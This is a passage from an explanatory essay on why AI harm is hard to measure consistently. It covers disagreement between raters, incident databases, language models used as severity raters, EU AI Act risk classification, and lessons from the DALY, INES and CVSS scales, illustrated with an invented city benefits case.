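- **Vague categories.** Both assessors know that a payment came seven weeks late, but one calls the effect "brief" and the other doesn't.
- **Missing facts.** The file doesn't record whether the tenant had to borrow money, so one assessor assumes a loan and the other assumes savings.
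- **Different values.** Both know everything about the case and understand the scale in the same way, but one considers two months of fear of eviction a grave harm and the other looks mainly at the money.

Each cause needs a different response. The city can define "brief" as less than a month and call the tenant to ask about loans, but neither step will help with a difference in values. In that case, the city has to decide whose judgement counts or report both. To find out which problem it has, the city could have the assessors rate the files again after each improvement. If they still disagree once they have full facts and clear definitions, the cause is probably a difference in values or one assessor's habit of giving higher ratings than the other.

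### How the incident databases code harm

Databases of AI incidents depend on this kind of judgement at every step, beginning with what to include. An entry in the AI Incident Database needs only an alleged harm or "near harm event" to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. The OECD would class the near misses as hazards. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a near miss in which self-driving Uber cars ran red lights. The editors have a separate category, "issues", for harm that has yet to occur, and plan to bring it into line with the OECD's hazards.

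The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which resembles the city's case, shows how hard it can be to decide what a single entry should cover. The authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues write that nobody can say exactly when the algorithm entered the process. It is just as unclear when the incident ended, because many children went into foster care and the damage to their families continued. An editor could record one incident or one for each family.

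The current version of *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) reports that in July 2026 the AI Incident Database had more than 1,500 entries and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor had more than 16,600. An estimate of how often AI causes harm would be about eleven times as high if it used the OECD's total. The two projects collect reports and define their terms differently, so neither total counts all the harm that AI does.

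CSET's framework, which annotators have applied to part of the AI Incident Database, separates tangible from intangible harm. Tangible harm requires an observable injury, loss or damage. Intangible harm usually can't be observed directly and often depends on social norms or culture. In the city's case, the missed rent money and the lost homes are tangible harms, while a loss of trust in the city would be intangible. CSET's annotators often couldn't tell whether an intangible harm had occurred or only might have.

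One of CSET's aims was to reduce variation between annotators. It repeatedly revised its definitions, examples and procedures, and added questions that directed annotators to the essential details. Paeth and colleagues report that this reduced the variation but did not remove it, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experiences. The paper gives no figure for the remaining variation.

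Another scheme on the same platform, which classifies the technical causes of failures, handles missing facts more openly. Annotators mark each cause as "known" or "potential" and record their reasons and the passage of the report they relied on. A later reader can then see whether two annotators disagreed about the evidence or made different guesses where there was none.

### A language model as the rater

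MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate the severity of every incident in the AI Incident Database. The company Arcola AI built and runs the software. The tracker has 13 categories of harm, each with five levels from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic". Ten come from CSET's work, and MIT added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to what people know or can find out) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. At the database's size in July 2026, a full run requires about 20,000 ratings, which would take human experts a very long time.

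One incident can involve several kinds of harm, so the category counts don't add up to the number of incidents. The tracker also rates incidents one at a time, so it misses harm that builds up over many events, such as job losses. MIT warns that the underlying reports vary in quality and that voluntary reporting biases the sample. It advises readers to treat trends as indicative and to check them by other means.

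"Negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. If a newspaper covers the city's wrong refusals but no journalist asks the tenants whether they lost sleep, the psychological harm is rated "Negligible". If journalists start to ask, the ratings will rise even if the tenants suffer no more than before. Canada's instruction to choose the lowest-scoring answer when the facts are unknown has a similar effect.

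MIT says the model agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. The article with the figures has not yet appeared. The comparison is weaker than it may sound, because a consensus is easier to match than another individual. Suppose two experts each match the consensus on 80% of yes-or-no questions, and their disagreements with it are unrelated. They will agree with each other on only 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A model that matched the consensus 68% of the time would fit MIT's description but be less reliable than either expert.

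Other tests of language models in this role have had mixed results. In a trial by Bieringer and colleagues, three people described five security incidents using the same set of fields. Their answers had an average overlap of 0.71, where 1 means identical, and they disagreed most about how to classify the harm. Two of the three had much less background in that subject than the third. ChatGPT's answers overlapped less with theirs, at around 0.55. The trial covered very few incidents, its measure does not correct for chance agreement, and newer models may do better.

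Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, used a model to extract from 9,705 database entries what companies, courts and others did after an incident. To check the results, they had a model from another developer compare 375 extracted statements with the source articles, and it judged 86.7% of the statements faithful. Most errors came from dropping the source's hedges or attributions, which could present a company's claim about its own actions as fact. No person made these judgements, so the figure measures how often one model rated another's output as faithful, and both models could be prone to the same errors.

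### Agreement on the kind of harm and on its severity

In *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) studied how people judge the harm that chatbots can do to disabled users. Four raters with lived experience of disability each rated 175 prompts, such as a question about how a blind person can cook an egg. Two raters then judged each of 525 answers from three models, including a harmful answer that told a blind user to touch a hot pan.

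| What the raters judged | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Type of disability a prompt concerns | Alpha 0.86 |
| How harmful a prompt is, from 1 to 5 | Alpha 0.63 |
| Severity, on three scales from mild to severe | Alpha 0.43 to 0.56 |
| Whether a model's answer is harmful | Kappa 0.31 on average |

The three severity scales covered how quickly somebody needs to respond, the legal consequences and the harm to the person. Raters agreed most on the most factual question and much less on severity.

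The raters nevertheless put the twelve categories of harm in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.99 between their rankings. They differed mainly in strictness: one rater's median harmfulness score was 2 and another's was 4. A regulator that only wanted to know which categories to examine first would get nearly the same answer from any of these raters. But if it imposed a duty on everything rated 3 or higher, the choice of rater would greatly affect what the duty covered.

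The correlation probably overstates how much raters agree on single cases, because each category contains at least ten prompts and individual differences partly cancel out in the averages. Kim and colleagues also report that raters gave their highest ratings to the categories that matched their own experience of disability, which is hard to reconcile with nearly identical rankings.

The two raters disagreed on 143 of the models' 525 answers. Agreement was lowest on pity (0.09) and on erasure, where a model ignores a disability that matters to the question (0.18). The share of harmful answers depends heavily on how the disputed answers are counted. It is 17.5% excluding the disputed answers and 23.6% after a fifth rater settled each dispute. It would be 40% if all the disputed answers were counted as harmful and 13% if none were.

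Raters agreed somewhat more when they named a kind of harm instead of grading it. Jiao and colleagues collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children, which two team members coded independently. On a random sample of 150, their agreement (alpha) was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for what had gone wrong. When the coders could not confirm from the reports that the harm had fully occurred, they could flag a plausible worst case, and kappa for this was only 0.58.

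Some of this disagreement came from unclear boundaries between categories, such as "improper" and "malicious" use. Some came from missing information, since 112 of the reports contained too little detail to assign a category of harm to the child. The coding scheme also allowed only one such category per incident. In one incident, a school's detection system mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. The team coded this as a loss of rights and freedoms because nobody was physically injured, but another rater could reasonably have given priority to the student's fear and chosen psychological harm.

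Raters can agree even more when they judge what a document covers. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), volunteers scored how reports on AI models covered seven kinds of social impact. Alpha was 0.75 for reports published when a model came out and 0.83 for later ones. Raters can tell whether a report covers privacy by reading it, but they can't settle how bad a loss of privacy is that way.

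Severity ratings don't always vary this much. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments, eight people rated 25 threats. After two practice examples, they answered 21 narrower questions about each threat instead of choosing a severity level, and a formula turned their answers into a severity band. Any two raters' answers led to the same band 92% of the time.

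This result is encouraging for questionnaires such as Canada's, which also derive a level from narrow questions. But the 92% isn't corrected for chance, and raters would often agree by chance if most of the threats fell into one band. A wide band can also hide disagreement, because raters who differ on several of the 21 questions may still reach the same band. And officials who rate an eviction lack a shared scoring system like the one security specialists have had for years.

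### Classifying systems under the AI Act

The AI Act's list of uses should leave less room for judgement than a severity scale. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) reports a very small test of this, in which five experts in AI ethics each judged the risk level of two open-source systems. All five considered a tool that ranks job applicants high-risk. For software that marks out structures in medical scans and predicts body statistics, three said high-risk, one said prohibited and one could not tell, so only three of the ten possible pairs of experts gave the same answer.

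The researchers chose the scan software because its classification depended on a disputable fact, so it isn't a typical case. Two experts said the documentation alone did not support applying the rule that made it high-risk. None of the experts were lawyers, and they had already seen the output of a tool that rated both systems high-risk, which may have swayed some of them towards that answer.

The same experts also rated 37 requirements that the tool had written for the two systems, and the results show that a low alpha can be misleading. For correctness, 91% of expert pairs agreed on whether a requirement was good or poor, yet alpha was −0.13. Almost every score was a 4 or a 5, and one expert always gave 5 while two others mostly gave 4. The experts agreed that the requirements were good, but their scores don't show that they would rank the requirements in a similar order.

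Larger studies have looked at the difficulty of classification without testing agreement. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, had 78 employees of a large company use an online tool that applies the Act's rules. They watched 11 of the employees, but each classified a different system, so nobody could compare two people's answers about the same one. Several of the 11 misread the questions about banned practices and considered how somebody might misuse the system instead of what it was for. Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 had trouble with particular questions, and nine of those 21 named the question about whether other EU product laws require an outside check.

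A decision tree can help with such problems. Hanif, Constantino and colleagues found that their decision tree made people without legal training faster and more accurate (*Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*, 2024).

The share of unclear cases suggests how much room raters have to disagree. appliedAI's *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) used drafts of the law and classified 18% of systems as high-risk, 42% as low-risk and 40% as unclear. The true share of high-risk systems in the sample could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* attributes some of the unclear results to a lack of information about the systems, which better legal drafting would not have fixed.

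appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* has since applied the final law to 628 German startups and could not conclusively classify 69 of them, or 11%. Of the rest, 25.4% had a high-risk use. The two samples are too different to show that the law became clearer by that much. The later study used legal expertise, a language model and manual checks to reach one result for each startup, so it doesn't show whether a second team would have reached the same one.

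### No test of the impact assessments themselves

No published study appears to have compared the results of independent assessors completing the same Canadian AIA, FRIA or HUDERIA assessment. Governments are therefore attaching legal duties to ratings whose consistency nobody has measured. Canada's peer review is useful but doesn't measure consistency, because reviewers start from the department's answers instead of rating the system independently.

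The Canadian government could fairly easily test whether departments agree by giving ten of them the same descriptions of 20 systems and comparing the impact levels they assign. It should also compare the individual answers, because two departments could disagree on a dozen questions and still reach the same level if the differences cancel out. They could also reach different levels because of a single answer, as the Employment Insurance assessment showed.

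Such a test would probably make the tool look more consistent than it is. The ten departments would all work from the same written facts, whereas in practice each has to find the facts itself and might miss some, such as the city's 40 evictions. To measure differences in fact-finding as well, the government would have to send two teams to investigate the same real system separately, which would cost more and annoy the department concerned.

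### Agreement on a scale that misses the harm

A measurement is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) calls reliability, which includes inter-rater agreement, necessary but not sufficient for validity. The city could get perfect agreement by defining the severity of a wrong refusal as the amount of money withheld. Any two clerks would read the same figure from the file, but their ratings would not reflect the evictions.

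For *Harm is not Universal*, Xu, Thieme and colleagues (2026) had AI models generate 2,400 images of people who are blind or have low vision and of people with dwarfism. Standard safety detectors agreed completely, passing every image. Disability experts then checked the images against guidelines written for the two communities and found harmful content in 32.2% of the first set and 37.5% of the second. Some images showed blind people going about their day in blindfolds, or adults with dwarfism as children. The detectors checked for content such as violence, hatred and sexual material, and had no category for these portrayals.

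The experts also agreed well with one another, with kappas of 0.65 and 0.97 on a sample of 100 images. But they applied shared guidelines, just as the detectors did, so their agreement alone doesn't show that they were right. Schnitzer and colleagues make the same point about their own study, in which four raters sorted 87 of the AI Act's requirements by type with a kappa of 0.69. All four had backgrounds in AI engineering or research and worked for the same institution. Lawyers might have agreed equally well on a different result. The better reason to trust the disability experts is that two advocacy organisations had helped check and refine their guidelines.

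Attempts to raise agreement can make a measure less valid. Canada's rule about unknown facts makes departments agree on the mildest answer whether or not it is true. Training raters until they agree can also reduce validity when they disagree because of their values. If seven out of ten tenants consider a two-month delay severe and only three out of ten officials do, training everyone to answer "moderate" would raise the kappa but hide from the city that tenants and officials judge the delay differently.

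## Why no common measure has emerged

Three explanations are common for why nobody has produced a measure that works for every AI system. Institutions may build measures to serve their own purposes, people may value the damaged interests too differently to agree on a single unit, or the field may be too young to have the data. Older scales for nuclear accidents, disease and software flaws help test these explanations.

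### Measures built for institutions

Metcalf, Moss and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021) that an "impact" is a stand-in for harm. Harm is what people live through, such as debt or the loss of a home. An impact is a standard quantity that an institution can record and act on, such as the number of overdue payments. Metcalf and colleagues call impacts "constructed" because somebody has to choose which quantity will represent which harm, for example by counting overdue payments instead of evictions. They don't mean that impacts are imaginary, since the overdue payments are real.

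On their account, that choice results from a relationship between an "actor", who must explain what a system does, and a "forum", which can judge the explanation and demand changes. In the invented case, the actor is the city. If its forum is a budget committee, the city will probably report the cost per claim. A housing court would want to know about evictions. Two cities with the same software but different forums could therefore use different measures.

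Older kinds of impact assessment faced a similar problem. Environmental assessors estimate how much a project would pollute a river, compared with what they would expect without it. The aim is partly to protect people's health, but the assessment doesn't measure illness. Linking the pollutant to harm takes a chemist who knows how a toxin moves through groundwater, a clinician who knows what it does to the body and a psychologist who knows how exposed children learn. Regulators have made serious mistakes in this process, such as permitting levels of lead that turned out to affect children's thinking and behaviour.

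Human rights assessments have a weaker forum for holding companies to account. In 2018, Facebook worked with a consulting firm to assess its role in the conflict in Myanmar. The report found impacts on rights such as security, privacy and freedom of expression. According to Metcalf and colleagues, it did not mention the refugee crisis, in which 650,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh. Facebook removed accounts linked to the military, but it decided which findings to act on, and no outside body could order it to do more.

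Government agencies often judge their own privacy assessments too. Metcalf and colleagues warn that an organisation that judges its own assessments can gradually define the law it is supposed to follow. If the city had to report "significant" delays and decided that anything under 90 days was insignificant, its report could omit most of its late payments.

A child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, helped staff decide which reports of abuse to investigate. As proxies for abuse, it predicted whether a child would be referred to the agency again and whether the authorities would place the child in foster care. Both outcomes depend on what neighbours and officials do, so they can miss abuse that nobody reports.

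Metcalf and colleagues ask assessors to do four things:

- keep each impact as close as possible to the harm it represents, and justify the connection
- combine technical knowledge with other kinds, including that of the people affected, and pay those people for their work
- submit the assessment to a forum that can order changes
- keep looking for harms that the existing measures miss

Metcalf and colleagues argue that a regulator can't just publish a list of impacts. A regulator has too little contact with the people affected, a company has an interest in the result, and outside auditors often can't see the design. The researchers want all these groups to reach a consensus.

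They think consensus is necessary because of what they call the "assessor's regress". An organisation does an assessment to find harms, but it can tell whether the assessment was adequate only if it already knows which harms it should have found. This seems too pessimistic, because harms also come to light in court records, homeless shelters and complaints. The city could compare its forecast of evictions with the courts' figures a year later. The comparison would miss some cases, but it wouldn't require everyone to agree first. The tenants, the supplier and the city treasurer may also never agree if they want different things.

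The institutional explanation fits many of the tools fairly well. ISO 31000 ties risk to an organisation's objectives, Canada's score allocates duties to departments, and FRIAct, most of whose authors work for a bank, rates how much effort a remedy would require from the organisation. But the evidence consists of case histories, and conflicting interests don't always prevent a common measure.

Nuclear safety, unlike AI, has a common scale for the severity of events. The International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) in 1990 to help governments tell the public how serious an event was. It runs from level 1 to level 7, and each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. The rating depends on radiation doses and releases, damage to barriers inside a facility, and the failure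 of safety measures. A near miss can therefore receive a rating even if no radiation escapes.

Governments and plant operators have reasons to play down nuclear accidents, but they were able to accept the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale partly because it measures so little. It doesn't count the hardship of evacuation, lost farmland or fear. Chernobyl and Fukushima are both rated level 7, the highest, although Chernobyl released several times as much radioactive material. Countries also rate their own events, and Japan took about a month to raise Fukushima to level 7.

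### Harms without a common unit

In *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, the same research group (Watkins, Moss and colleagues, 2021) calls the choice of what counts as an impact essentially ethical, because it puts some concerns or communities ahead of others. They also point out that some effects are easier to assess than others. For example, a building project's effect on a city's tax revenue is much easier to estimate than its effect on a neighbourhood's sense of community.

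People can disagree about how much weight to give a harm, or about whether one harm can be weighed against another at all. Suppose one councillor considers an eviction as bad as 10 late payments, and another considers it as bad as 100. They disagree about the weight but could use the same unit. A third councillor says that no number of late payments could equal an eviction, so no weight will satisfy this councillor. Lawyers who refuse to trade one right against another take a similar position.

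Health researchers have dealt with the first kind of disagreement since the early 1990s, when they introduced the disability-adjusted life year (DALY). One DALY is the loss of one year of healthy life:

DALYs = years of life lost + (disability weight × years lived with the condition)

The disability weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state equivalent to death. If someone lives with blindness for 20 years and then dies 10 years early, a weight of 0.2 for blindness gives 14 disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), and a weight of 0.6 gives 22.

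Both weights have been used officially. The early weights came from panels of health professionals, who put blindness at about 0.6. For the 2010 edition of the Global Burden of Disease study, researchers asked about 30,000 people in several countries which of two people with different conditions was healthier. The weight for blindness fell to about 0.2 because the researchers had asked different people a different question.

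Critics also object to counting a year lived with a disability as less than a year without one. The original method gave extra weight to years lived in early adulthood, which critics also disputed, and less weight to years in the future. The researchers later dropped both adjustments.

Yet the surveys suggest that people's values are similar enough for a common unit. Each survey's results correlated at 0.9 or higher with the combined results, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75. The disabled raters who judged chatbot prompts also ranked the categories of harm almost identically, though some were much stricter than others. A similar survey could probably produce weights for some AI harms. There is little direct evidence either way, because researchers have mostly asked experts to rate AI harms rather than asking the public to trade them off.

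The health surveys also had an easier task because they compared one loss of health with another. Respondents didn't have to weigh blindness against an unfair trial. If each of the 40 evictions in the city led to a year of depression with a weight of 0.4, the DALY total would be 16, with nothing added for the loss of the homes themselves.

### A young field with little data

In 2024, the OECD still described "AI incident" as an emerging term. Sidhu and colleagues found no standard way of monitoring incidents, and the signs of a failure are often spread across several organisations. In the city's case, the supplier has the software logs, the appeals office has the complaints and the courts have the eviction orders. Someone would have to combine these records to count the 40 lost homes.

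This lack of data is partly a choice. *A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments* (Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of a parole board that introduced machine-learning forecasts gradually. The researcher could compare cases with and without a forecast to see whether the share of inmates released, the kinds of inmates released, or arrests after release changed. The city could learn about evictions in much the same way by introducing its software one district at a time.

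The field's newness is also a weak explanation by itself. The United States has required environmental assessments since 1970, and assessors still have no single unit for measuring both river pollution and the loss of a bird species.

Software security has a common scale and plenty of data. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. A rater answers eight questions, such as whether an attacker needs physical access and how badly an attack would damage the confidentiality of data, and a formula turns the answers into a score. FIRST, an association of security teams, maintains the system, and a public American database lists scores for known flaws. One analysis covered about 40,000 flaws from 1999 to 2009.

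Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, had 196 regular users of CVSS rate common types of flaw. For an attack in which harmful code sits on a web page and runs when somebody visits, 58% said it required action by a user, although the official examples answer this question. With that split, two randomly chosen raters would agree only about 51% of the time.

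Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same flaws again. For 68% of them, at least one flaw ended up in a different severity band. The band changed in 51 of the 118 repeat ratings, or 43%. Years of experience with the system made no measurable difference, but people who consulted the official documents while rating did better. About 30% had never read them.

One participant bypassed the questions by choosing an answer that lowered the score to the level that seemed right. A city could do the same to keep its benefit system below a threshold.

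*The Flaw Within: Identifying CVSS Score Discrepancies in the NVD* identifies 12,866 entries in the National Vulnerability Database that have identical or similar descriptions but widely different scores. Collecting more entries wouldn't resolve the inconsistency, because the raters disagree about what the categories mean. For AI, better data could show how many people a system harms and for how long, but it wouldn't settle how to classify or weigh those harms.

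Most users in the study by Wunder and colleagues knew that CVSS scores differed between raters and still found the system useful. A company with 5,000 known flaws has to decide which to fix first, and a rough order is better than none. Treating the score as a measure of risk is a bigger problem, and FIRST warns against it. Over half of the participants used CVSS in their risk assessments.

### What the older scales needed

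The three scales share some features that AI assessment lacks.

| Scale | What it measures | Who looks after it | Shared data | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALY | Lost health | The World Health Organization and a research institute in Seattle | Records and surveys of deaths and illness | Income, housing, rights |
| INES | Nuclear and radiation events | The International Atomic Energy Agency, with the OECD's nuclear agency | Events that governments report | Hardship of evacuation, economic loss, fear |
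| CVSS | Flaws in software | FIRST | A public database of flaws | Financial loss, injury, public feeling |

Several organisations might maintain a scale for AI harm, including the OECD and the international standards bodies, but none has that role. Data are also scarce, but the biggest obstacle is probably the breadth of the term. "AI harm" covers any damage that a certain kind of software can do, from a wrong diagnosis to a stolen password, rather than one type of damage such as lost health. A common measure would have to compare nearly every kind of harm, and nobody has such a measure for harm from other causes either.

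Differences in values therefore seem to be the best explanation for why AI harm has no single unit. They explain much less well why two cities with the same software count evictions differently, since the cities could count them the same way without agreeing on how bad an eviction is. The institutional explanation is stronger here, because each city counts what its own forum asks for.

### Attempts to standardise

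In an early review, Stahl and colleagues collected 181 documents up to September 2021 and identified 38 that gave practical guidance on assessing the impact of AI. Universities had produced 16 of them, public bodies 9, civil society groups 5, companies and industry bodies 5, and standards or professional bodies 3.

The guides had much in common. Most set out steps, usually with a list of questions, and many involved the people affected. Human rights were the most frequent topic, while few guides covered the environment and only one separated short-term risks from medium- and long-term ones. The review found no full agreement on content, structure or use. According to the review, grading could be highly subjective, and a process general enough for any system might never be scientifically precise.

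Stahl and colleagues concluded that these assessments work best as a way to make people reflect and talk. On that view, the lack of a common measure matters less, because two cities can have a useful discussion without using the same units. The review is now mainly of historical interest because it found few references to legal duties or penalties, and laws such as the EU AI Act have since tied duties to assessments. A regulator enforcing such a duty can't rely on the vague grades that would be enough for a city that only wants to reflect.

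Other researchers have tried to map the tools onto one another. *Roles of Standardised Criteria in Assessing Societal Impact of AI* (Skoric, Sileno and Ghebreab, 2024) compares assessment processes by their underlying norms, procedural rules, methods, involvement of affected people, and oversight. This helps an organisation see that one tool lacks outside oversight or that another involves no consultation.

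Mapping the results is much harder, because similar words cover different things. HUDERIA's "scope" includes duration, while other tools rate duration separately, so a "large" scope in HUDERIA has no exact counterpart in those tools. Converting a Canadian Level II into a FRIAct score requires going back to the facts of the case.

The OECD chose to standardise the facts that people report. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) draws on 88 criteria from four sources: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, its portal of product recalls, its monitor of AI incidents, and the independent AI Incident Database. The framework keeps 10 criteria that appeared in at least three of the sources and adds 19 to fill gaps, for a total of 29. Because three of the sources belong to the OECD, a criterion could meet the three-source threshold without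 appearing in the independent database.

Seven of the 29 are mandatory:

- a title
- a description of the incident
- how the AI system is related to it
- information about the person reporting
- supporting material
- severity
- the type of harm

Severity has five labels, from "hazard" to "disaster", plus "other". The number of people affected, deaths, injuries and financial losses are optional. So are the date, the country and the name of the system, which could make it hard to tell whether two reports describe the same event. No criterion covers whether the harm is reversible.

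Suppose one city has 40 evictions and another has 4,000. Both could tick "serious incident" and "economic/property", leave the optional fields blank and submit complete reports. Requiring so few fields makes sense for a framework that lets anyone file a report, since a tenant may know nothing about the software or the other victims. But it standardizes the forms without making the amounts of harm comparable.

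The OECD's policy database lists the *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents* as non-binding, and countries can make more of its criteria mandatory. Perset and colleagues expect reports to vary and hope the differences will show how countries perceive incidents.

Other reporting forms already differ. Sidhu and colleagues compared the OECD's framework with a draft form from the European Commission and a proposal from CSET. CSET's proposal includes whether the harm can be remedied. The Commission's form includes a field for the incident's end date but doesn't define it, so the city could enter the day it fixed the software or the day the last tenant was paid. The form also focuses on harm to users, which, read narrowly, would exclude the tenants because city employees use the system.

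### Which differences need reconciling

Sidhu and colleagues want conflicting definitions reconciled because definitions create duties, but they think several taxonomies (sets of categories for sorting incidents) can usefully coexist. The city's supplier needs incidents sorted by technical cause to repair the software, while a housing charity needs them sorted by harm.

The distinction between taxonomies and definitions is sensible, but it does not hold when a law attaches duties to categories. Under the AI Act, the deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the kind of harm. Classifying an event as a disruption of infrastructure rather than damage to property can therefore change the deadline, so rival taxonomies cause the same problems as rival definitions.

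Some conflicts between definitions also cause more trouble than others. If one country requires reports of any injury and another only of deaths, every death reportable in the second is also reportable in the first, so a company can prepare one set of records and filter it. If the second country instead requires reports of financial loss, neither definition contains the other, and the company has to check each event against both. Regulators could avoid much of this extra work by sharing component definitions, such as a rule for counting injured people, while keeping different thresholds.

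Making definitions identical can also narrow what a law covers. When New York replaced its definitions with California's, developers got a single test in two large states, but New York gave up wording that would have covered serious failures of control before anyone was hurt.

### Lenient choices and fixed values

An organisation that can choose among many measures has more chances to look good. The city's system would pass FRIAct with a score of 21.9, reach Level III on the Canadian questionnaire if the assessor considered evictions, and register no harm under California's threshold for catastrophes. A supplier could try several tools and publish only the most favourable result without lying. Skoric and colleagues accept that no single assessment suits every case, but they warn that developers may put their own interests first where norms are weak. To limit this freedom, they suggest a template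 for the process. Stahl and colleagues raise the related worry of "ethics washing", in which a company uses talk of ethics to avoid regulation.

These are arguments about incentives, and neither paper measures how often companies shop around for a lenient tool. But the incentive is strong enough to justify a precaution, such as a regulator requiring the city to state which measure it will use before it sees any results, as medical researchers do when they register a trial.

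A single compulsory standard would stop people from choosing whichever standard suits them, but it would build one set of values into every assessment. Every health ministry that relied on the official DALY figures inherited their judgement of how severe blindness is, both when its weight was 0.6 and when it fell to 0.2. A mistake in a universal standard is also harder to notice, because there is no rival figure to compare it with. Watkins and colleagues therefore see the present variety as an opportunity to argue about what assessments should cover before institutions settle into fixed habits.

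Organisations would also learn to perform well on whatever the standard measured. If it measured the average number of days until payment, the city could lower that average by speeding up easy appeals and letting hard ones wait, even if more tenants lost their homes.

A partial answer is to standardise the counts but not the weights. Every city would report wrong refusals, days of delay and evictions under the same rules, and councils, charities and courts could then apply their own weights and publish them. The supplier couldn't choose a lenient way of counting, and nobody would have to accept an official weight for the loss of a home. This would work only for harms that somebody has decided to count, so the figures would still omit the neighbours who never applied, whatever weights people chose.
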